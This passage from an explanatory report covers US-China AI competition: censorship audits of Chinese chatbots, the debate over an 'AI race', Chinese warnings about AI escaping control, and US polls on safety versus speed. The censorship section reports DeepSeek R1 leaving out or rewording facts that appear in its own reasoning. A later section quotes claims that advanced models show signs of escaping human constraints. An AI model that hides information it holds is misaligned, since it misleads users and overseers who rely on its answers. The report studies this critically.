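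The lower figures for languages other than Chinese are more relevant to foreign opinion, since few foreigners write to chatbots in Chinese. But auditors disagree about how much language matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The results in English, French and Japanese were almost the same as in Mandarin. This may be because the filters work in every language, or because the subjects were so sensitive that the models never give frank answers about them.

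The slant can also appear in answers about subjects that have little to do with China. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked chatbots about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese government messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Users asking about another country may be less likely to notice a Chinese official view because they have less reason to expect one.

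Auditors should not count refusals alone, because a model can answer nearly every question and still mislead. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts on censored subjects in *R1dacted* (2025). But when *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) tested Qwen and four other Chinese chatbots on false claims that favour Beijing, the five together failed to give accurate information 60% of the time.

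The 60% figure also needs some care because NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, treated "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim, although this is partly a dispute about sovereignty. Other claims were easier to check.

A chatbot can also refuse a question for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere, but it counted some responses as refusals when the model only said it did not know the person.

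Companies have since replaced most of the models in these audits, and newer ones may behave differently. China Media Project (2025) found that the May 2025 version of R1 recited more slogans than earlier versions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only ability and cost, so it does not show whether this continued.

### Facts that disappear before the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can see what the answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1's reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning, but the answer omitted or reworded it.

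In such cases the model had the information, so missing training data cannot explain the omission. Its later training probably taught it what to leave out. Other researchers have recovered suppressed facts from downloaded Qwen models by having them continue a text instead of answering a question in a chat. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, so the absence of a subject from that reasoning does not prove that the model lacks information about it.

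Most users will not check answers this way, because a fluent answer gives them no reason to suspect that a fact is missing. A refusal is easier to notice than an omission, and might even send a curious person to another source, as the blocking of Instagram did inside China.

### American models are not free of it

American models also learn from text that Chinese censors and propagandists have influenced. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In another audit by NewsGuard, eleven chatbots, most of them Western, repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the amount of state-sponsored material on Chinese-language websites.

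American models still do much better on equivalent questions. NewsGuard tested ten Western models on two of the ten claims from its 2025 audit, and according to The Decoder, only Meta's Llama failed to rebut a claim, in one instance. Two claims are too few for a precise comparison, but the result agrees with Pan and Xu's.

American companies sometimes interfere with their chatbots' political answers too. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards one political topic. Users and reporters noticed and could complain publicly. No American law requires chatbots to support the ruling party's ideology, so a user who doubts one company's model can try a competitor's, whereas competing companies in China must all follow the same rules.

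### Do users believe the answers?

None of these audits measured whether users' opinions changed. To show that a slanted chatbot changes beliefs, researchers would have to question people before and after they used it, and compare them with people who used an unslanted one.

The closest experiment varied a chatbot's stated nationality, not what it said. For *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot for three rounds in April 2026. Half of the debates were about government surveillance and half about whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, but all of them debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's stated view.

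Participants changed their views substantially. Those who thought the chatbot was Chinese trusted its honesty and goodwill less beforehand, but the label made no measurable difference to how much its arguments persuaded them. So the low trust in Chinese AI models that people report in polls may not protect them from persuasion. However, the chatbot was not actually Chinese, had no party line to defend and did not discuss China. Someone might accept a Chinese chatbot's argument about social media and still reject its account of Xinjiang.

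*DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations with language models shifted people's beliefs across 65 policy questions. Discussing each issue caused the shift, not simply using a chatbot, and the choice of model made no significant difference. These questions were not about China either, so the result does not show that Chinese censorship changes people's beliefs.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have people ask about China using either an original Chinese model or a copy retrained to answer freely, then question them again a month later. They would also need to know how often people ordinarily ask chatbots about Chinese politics, because someone who uses Kimi only to write software may never see a censored answer.

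## Who promotes the idea of a race, and who disputes it?

The main promoters of the idea of an AI race are American company heads, officials and advisers. Chinese state media have done little to spread it, and Chinese officials usually reject the phrase "AI race". Some critics conclude that the race is largely an American story, told by people who profit from it. These critics have good evidence about who tells the story and who profits, but less evidence about what China is doing.

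### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. People in American technology and defence noticed immediately. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

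*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But the idea of a race gained official backing in 2021 from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the Biden administration's chip export controls of October 2022.

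After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, senior officials began to worry that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others permanently. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

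DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's success showed Trump had been right to revoke the order. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military contracts, attended the inauguration and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

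The new Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed the definition of winning. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. Sacks said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology instead of China's, which is a reason to sell chips abroad rather than withhold them.

### One argument, opposite policies

People have used the race argument, or a close relative of it, to support very different policies. Most of these examples come from Transformer:

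| Who | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | 2018 | No strict limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| Campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | 2025 | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
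| Anthropic | 2025 | Tighter controls on chip sales to China |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Looser controls on chip sales to China |

Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to American leadership but draw opposite conclusions about selling chips to China, so people who want the United States to win can still disagree about what the government should do. Their positions also fit their businesses, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that want them. Yet Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips while defending sales of others.

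The race argument has had mixed success against regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that China would otherwise win. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and California passed SB 53 that autumn. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois continued to regulate AI anyway.

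In September 2026 politicians turned the race argument against some of the companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower progress in AI, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump told reporters that his only concern was that the country might not win, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026), and later posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", as quoted in Savage Minds' *The Blind Leading the Sighted*.

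### Does deregulation make a country safer?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, accepts that AI matters for national security and asks whether dropping safety rules would improve it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
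2. Safety rules slow companies down a lot.
3. The lead improves security by more than the missing rules harm it.

Abiri disputes the first by citing a test-score gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A percentage gap is a poor measure of the lead, though, and American companies have stayed months ahead throughout. Chinese companies catch up with each advance quickly, but by then the Americans have made another. Speed therefore seems to give companies a short lead that they must keep renewing, which has some value but much less than permanent dominance would.

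On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Much of the research behind this is about pollution rules, and one review found that these usually had little effect on competitiveness. Pollution is a rather distant comparison, but the assumption is at least much weaker for modest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, than for a long pause.

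Abiri's case against the third assumption is the strongest. A lead over China does not protect Americans from a criminal who uses an American model to break into a hospital's computers, or from a small group that uses one to design a biological weapon. In the longer term, governments that hurry to build AGI may build something they cannot control. Abiri's title plays on "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that either side could destroy the other. In Abiri's version, each country drops its rules out of fear of the other, which leaves both less safe.

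Abiri argues that the same fear weakens international agreements, because governments that expect to compete will sign only general principles that nobody enforces. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain then declined to sign even a non-binding closing statement, which China signed. But Britain said it declined because the text was too vague on global governance and national security, so the race argument does not explain every weak agreement.

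### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who co-wrote the 2018 warning, questions whether China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting world dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He acknowledges that some of them believe it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, that most influential policy advisers doubted it was close, and that nobody had found a Chinese Manhattan Project. Official plans instead focused on using AI throughout the economy, partly so that China could rely less on cheap exports. They think the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of China to argue against regulation.

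An article in Transformer gives further evidence, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and believe it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

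The AI+ Initiative is an economic plan and would not include a secret military project, so the fact that it doesn't mention superintelligence is only moderate evidence about China's other aims. China's official language has also changed slightly, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. But the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less dramatic goal.

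### The case that the race is real

The Chinese state wants to be strong in AI and is spending money on it. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the AI industry and its suppliers, and the government launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. American companies spend far more, but these sums are large enough to cast doubt on the claim that China isn't competing.

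China's armed forces want AI too. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the party congress that the military should develop unmanned and "intelligent" combat capabilities faster, and the purchasing records that CSET studied show the army buying AI chips. Military drones and targeting software do not require AGI, so they give American defence officials a reason to worry about Chinese AI whether or not China wants superintelligence.

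The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have said that they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it his company's main objective (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that American companies can race without a government plan, Chinese ones can too. Their main shortage is computing power, so the best evidence that they are not racing at full speed may partly reflect the export controls.

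Rejecting a claim just because the person making it profits from it is also a mistake, since the claim may still be true. Critics can find a selfish motive behind almost any position on AI. When Amodei, Altman and Musk said they favoured slower progress, Savage Minds took it as testimony against their own interests, whereas China Daily saw a plan to preserve American dominance. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it entrench American companies. The critics' own funding can raise questions too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supports groups that helped shape Biden's chip policy.

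Much of the disagreement disappears when people say which race they mean. China competes with the United States to sell AI and to use it in factories and the military, and China stated in its 2017 plan that it wanted to lead. There is little public evidence that the Chinese government is making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first.

### Two Cold War mistakes

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely says he thinks that Americans are repeating with China the mistake they made over the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s many American politicians and defence officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. It had launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about its rockets, and American intelligence forecast in 1958 that it could have 500 such missiles within a few years.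 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that it did not exist. Lovely writes that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles when the United States had dozens.

Americans have also underestimated their rivals. In September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought that the Soviet Union would most likely get its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. It had capable physicists and had stolen designs from the Manhattan Project, much as Chinese AI companies have strong researchers and ways to learn from American models. In a milder case, according to Zhang (2026), officials in Washington assumed for years that the American lead in AI was large and durable, and DeepSeek's release came as a shock.

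The missile gap shows that respected officials can badly overestimate a rival, but not that they are doing so now. In both cases, officials had little direct evidence. Satellites eventually settled the argument about missiles because missiles are large and easy to count. Testers can measure the models that Chinese companies release, but satellites can't detect unreleased models or a company's best ideas.

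### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the race

Chinese officials usually present the race as an American obsession. *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), a column in the state-run Global Times, mocks American fear of Chinese AI as the latest episode in a drama that has run since the Cold War. The newspaper called Anthropic's proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook" in September 2026, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" and "vicious competition".

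In August 2026 Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, argued in the China Daily essay *Beyond the AI race* that who is winning matters less than what kind of future each country is trying to build. Xiao describes one vision of AI as a strategic asset to guard with export controls and alliances, and another of AI as a public good to share. Xiao credits China with the second, citing a new World AI Cooperation Organization and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Xiao also calls on the two governments to discuss safety standards and crisis communication.

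But Xiao opens with the Kimi K3 model and a list of China's strengths, and calls the country a "rising global AI leader". Chinese writers often say both that the race is the wrong way to think about AI and that China is doing very well in it. Chinese policy is also less generous than the contrast suggests. The government censors the models that Chinese companies share, and it has its own export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many advanced products.

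On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). In almost the same words Western researchers have used for years, Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans intended and could even threaten human survival.

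This warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries, and complains about "certain countries" that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan recommends starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not list AI that escapes human control among them.

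### Are such texts sincere?

A warning is evidence of real concern only if a government without that concern would have been less likely to publish it. Outsiders therefore ask first who the readers are. Xiao wrote in English for foreigners, whom a government would naturally want to reassure. *Qiushi* published its essay in Chinese, and party officials read the journal to learn what the leadership thinks, so the warning is probably not meant only for foreigners.

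The concern also appears in several places, which makes it less likely to be one writer's opinion. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") (Qiushi, 2026), an extract published on the journal's website on November 27, kept the passage on human survival and left out the complaints about export controls. In January, the party's main newspaper had already published a conversation about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Chinese safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025 also cover loss of control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a newer framework includes a warning that AI development may begin to accelerate itself.

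The hardest test of China's calls for cooperation is whether its government will accept a disadvantage. China makes its companies follow state standards and undergo security assessments, but partly for political censorship. It has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has offered to accept, according to CNA. China also gains from calling for cooperation, because the country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down or shares its technology.

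By this standard, parts of the Chinese leadership probably do see losing control of AI as a real danger, but rank it below economic growth and access to chips. The same criticism could fairly apply to many Americans. American companies have warned of human extinction while building ever more powerful models, and a Chinese reader could easily conclude that the warnings are insincere.

### How a false belief can start a real race

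Even if China is not racing, it may start if its leaders think the United States is. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, a second sees those actions as a threat and responds in kind, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

A simple model shows how much depends on belief. Suppose that each country can either show restraint or race, and that the American government values the four possible outcomes like this:

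| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US shows restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

The United States does best if both countries show restraint and worst if it alone does. If it believes China will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

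An American government that is 80% confident that China will show restraint will therefore hold back. If advisers and lobbyists persuade it that the true figure is 60%, it will race, even though China has done nothing new. If China's leaders have the same preferences, they will respond to the American effort by lowering their own estimate of American restraint and racing too, which will make the advisers' initially false claim true.

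The result depends on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 5 to the United States instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and calming fears would not change that. Someone who expects the winner to control both superintelligence and the world might well choose 5, while someone who thinks haste could leave nobody in control of superintelligence would choose a much lower number. So the warning about self-fulfilling beliefs is most convincing to people who already think racing is dangerous for the winner.

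Some events fit the model. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead China to seek ways to pressure the United States, possibly including over Taiwan. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. But China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022, so it is unclear how much the controls added to that effort.

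American language may also weaken the people in China who favour caution. The first line of the White House's AI plan, released in July 2025 just before a large AI conference in Shanghai, says that the United States is racing for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for those in China who argue for safety measures. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". A Chinese official could now quote the president as evidence that Washington is racing to superintelligence, though the evidence would be imperfect. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to such a race would hardly keep loosening its controls on chip sales to its rival.

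The missile gap that Kennedy warned about in 1960 did not exist then, but it became real within ten years. His administration learned in 1961 that the United States was ahead, but still deployed 1,000 new missiles. The Soviet Union, far behind and humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, began a huge programme of its own, and by 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one, since the Soviet Union had other motives too.

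## Does concern about China make Americans want faster AI and fewer rules?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between safety and speed, more of them usually choose safety. Support for caution is lower when pollsters present falling behind as a consequence. Some evidence suggests that reminding people about China moves them towards speed, but few researchers have tested this properly.

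### Wanting both

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% giving at least a 6. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. The ratings do not fully support that conclusion, because the question did not ask people to weigh leadership against other goals, and someone who gave leadership a 10 could consider safety just as important.

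CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted AI development to slow down. Very few wanted to stop it completely.

The clearest example comes from the Quinnipiac University poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, in which 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies") that 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation, while 69% said it was important to keep competing with China. Those two figures add up to 150%, so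 at least half of all respondents must have held both views.

When Americans rate several goals for AI policy, they put competing with China fairly low. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September 2026. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal of government policy, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The share for competing with China is close to the 43% who called American leadership extremely or very important in Pew Research Center's June survey.

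People can want both an American lead and stricter AI rules without contradicting themselves. Some may agree with the Astral Codex Ten essay that sensible rules would hardly slow American companies. Others may want the United States to stay ahead by holding China back. In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research found majority support for keeping the American lead, for slowing China's AI development, and for stricter rules at home. Tom Swartz, the firm's head of product, describes these results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

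Voters may even see the US lead in AI as a way to make AI safer. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, Time reported. Only 23% preferred to build such a system as fast as possible and outpace China. The first option is attractive partly because it combines the lead with caution, and it leaves out how the United States would get China to obey.

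### What people choose when the two conflict

Pollsters have also asked people to weigh speed against caution in AI development. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful and rapid development. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, Gallup asked whether the government should keep safety rules even if that slows development. Change Research asked about losing the lead to China in April 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll about slowing down and possibly falling behind.

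The table compares these with three polls that asked about leadership or speed without asking people to trade one for the other. The AP-NORC figures on speed come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| Source | Sponsor or pollster | Date and sample | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
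| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025, adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Fox News | Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
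| Swartz | Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard | Politico | September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |
| Labow | AP and NORC | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
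| El Balad | Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Pause, slow, continue or speed up powerful AI | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% continue, 5% speed up |

None of these polls found a majority in favor of speed. The sponsors' interests do not explain this. Change Research works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, but a Democratic and a Republican pollster run the Fox News poll together. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete in technology, and their poll has one of the largest majorities for safety rules.

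The size of the majority is much less certain, because few of the questions mention a downside to caution. In the Fox News poll, the rapid option includes keeping the country ahead of its rivals, but the careful option doesn't mention the risk of falling behind. A voter who thinks careful American companies would still beat Chinese ones could pick the careful option without seeing any trade-off. The word "careful" is also appealing in itself.

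Gallup told respondents that rules might slow AI development, but did not mention a possible Chinese lead. It also asked about *maintaining* rules, which makes the cautious answer sound like leaving things as they are. The United States had few binding federal rules on AI safety in 2025, so some people who chose to maintain them may have been thinking of rules that did not exist.

Change Research and Politico put the race argument to voters more directly, and got different results. One asked about stricter rules and the other about slowing down. Many people may expect rules to make companies behave better without delaying them much, whereas slowing down is itself a delay. If so, a majority could accept some risk to the American lead for safety laws, but not for a long pause.

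### How much the wording matters

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters, asking its questions in several forms. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal activity under the second option. It was lowest when they were asked only about national-security testing of the most capable models, with no alternative to make the proposal look moderate.

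In the same poll, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. Quoting just one of these results could mislead readers about how much support a ban has. Similarly, support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose a regulated data centre instead.

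A survey question that offers only "stricter rules" or "beating China" measures only which of the two people prefer. Most people who choose speed might choose a third option if they had one, such as testing the most powerful models while other AI development goes ahead.

The institute's largest majorities came from questions that asked voters whether they agreed with a statement, without offering an alternative. In these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, which may inflate these figures. The questions also didn't mention China, so the results don't show how many voters would still want to wait if a Chinese company went ahead.

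In the Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were still split on slowing down and risking the lead. That is less support for caution than Fox News found when it asked about unspecified "potential risks" rather than extinction. Mentioning that caution could put the lead at risk seems to affect answers more than mentioning the danger of AI, although the two polls differ in too many ways to prove it.

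Someone who thinks extinction is possible can still have a coherent reason to reject slowing down. If Chinese companies would build the same dangerous system a few months later, an American slowdown would change who built it without preventing it from being built. Another person might think the possibility is remote, since a "real possibility" could mean 1% to one respondent and 50% to another.

### Republicans, Democrats and age

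Concern about competition divides the parties more than concern about safety does. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, and 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The parties differed more in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to consider competition with countries like China a high priority, and in Politico's poll Trump's voters stood out for wanting to keep the lead.

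Even so, Republicans generally do not favour dropping the rules. Vigers and Lall report that 79% of them would keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development. In April 2026, after Change Research warned respondents that the United States might lose its lead to China, more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them. A year earlier, a majority of Republicans had accepted stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Swartz does not report a Republican majority on the later question, so Republican support may have weakened, or Republicans may mind losing to China more than losing to foreign companies in general.

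Differences by age are harder to interpret. In Fox News' December poll, which mentioned China, voters under 30 leaned more towards careful development, and those aged 65 and over were more willing to forge ahead. Six weeks later, the same pollsters asked 1,005 voters about the speed at which Americans were adopting AI, without mentioning China. Older voters were more likely than younger ones to say it was too fast, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026).

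One explanation is that older Americans dislike rapid change but dislike losing to China even more. That fits Pew's finding that they care most about American leadership. But AP-NORC also left China out of its question about speed, and its younger respondents were more concerned than its older ones. The questions also covered different things, since someone can want AI laboratories to be cautious and still use a chatbot every day. With only a few hundred people in each age group, it's too early to say that concern about China changes older voters' minds.

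### Do people who fear China want more speed?

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that China is more advanced in AI, and women are more likely than men to say so, but Democrats and women are also more cautious about AI. The groups that lean towards speed are those that care most about American leadership. This suggests that support for faster AI depends more on wanting the United States to win than on thinking it is losing, although comparisons between groups cannot rule out that thinking China is ahead makes some individuals want faster AI.

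In RAND's survey, people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. They were hardly more worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's general views of China, not their knowledge of AI. If that is right, a trade deal or a crisis over Taiwan could change opinions on the race even if the technology stayed the same.

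Neither comparison can establish cause. Nationalism, for example, could make someone both fear China and dislike regulation. Persuading that person that China was harmless would then not make them want more rules. To measure the race argument's effect, researchers need to test whether people answer differently after hearing it.

### Asking before and after

America's New Majority Project, a polling project led by the former Republican speaker Newt Gingrich, came close to this in 2024. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. It then had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. America's New Majority Project reports these results:

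| | Before | After thinking about China |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Neither or unsure | 15% | 17% |

Support for faster AI development rose by 14 points, and support for restrictions led it by 17 points instead of 47. This is the best evidence that the race argument can weaken support for regulation. It is also evidence that the argument's effect is limited, since half of the public still wanted restrictions immediately after a reminder about China. The group that ran the poll had no obvious interest in finding this.

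In the same poll, 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only 33% ended up wanting development as quickly as possible. At least some people therefore considered China the greater danger and still didn't want the fastest possible development. Among the youngest adults, only 23% considered China the greater danger.

But the poll had no comparison group. When researchers ask the same people twice, the second answer can change for reasons other than the argument they heard in between. Respondents may guess what the pollster hopes to hear, assume that a repeated question calls for a different answer, or answer carelessly, which tends to raise the less popular option. For example, if a fifth of the sample had picked one of the three answers at random the second time, support for speed would have risen from 19% to about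 22% (0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 33%). That would explain only 3 of the 14 points, but nobody can tell how much the other two reasons contributed.

Repeating a question can also hide a real effect, because people may stick to an answer they no longer believe in order to appear consistent. A survey experiment avoids all these problems, because nobody answers twice and careless respondents are about equally common in both groups. To detect a 5-point shift reliably, it would need roughly 3,200 people split into two equal groups, more than most polls in this section had.

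### An experiment on arms race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who both study AI policy, ran a randomized experiment in a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. They published the results in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report on American attitudes to AI.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A comparison group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

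1. **Staying ahead.** The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
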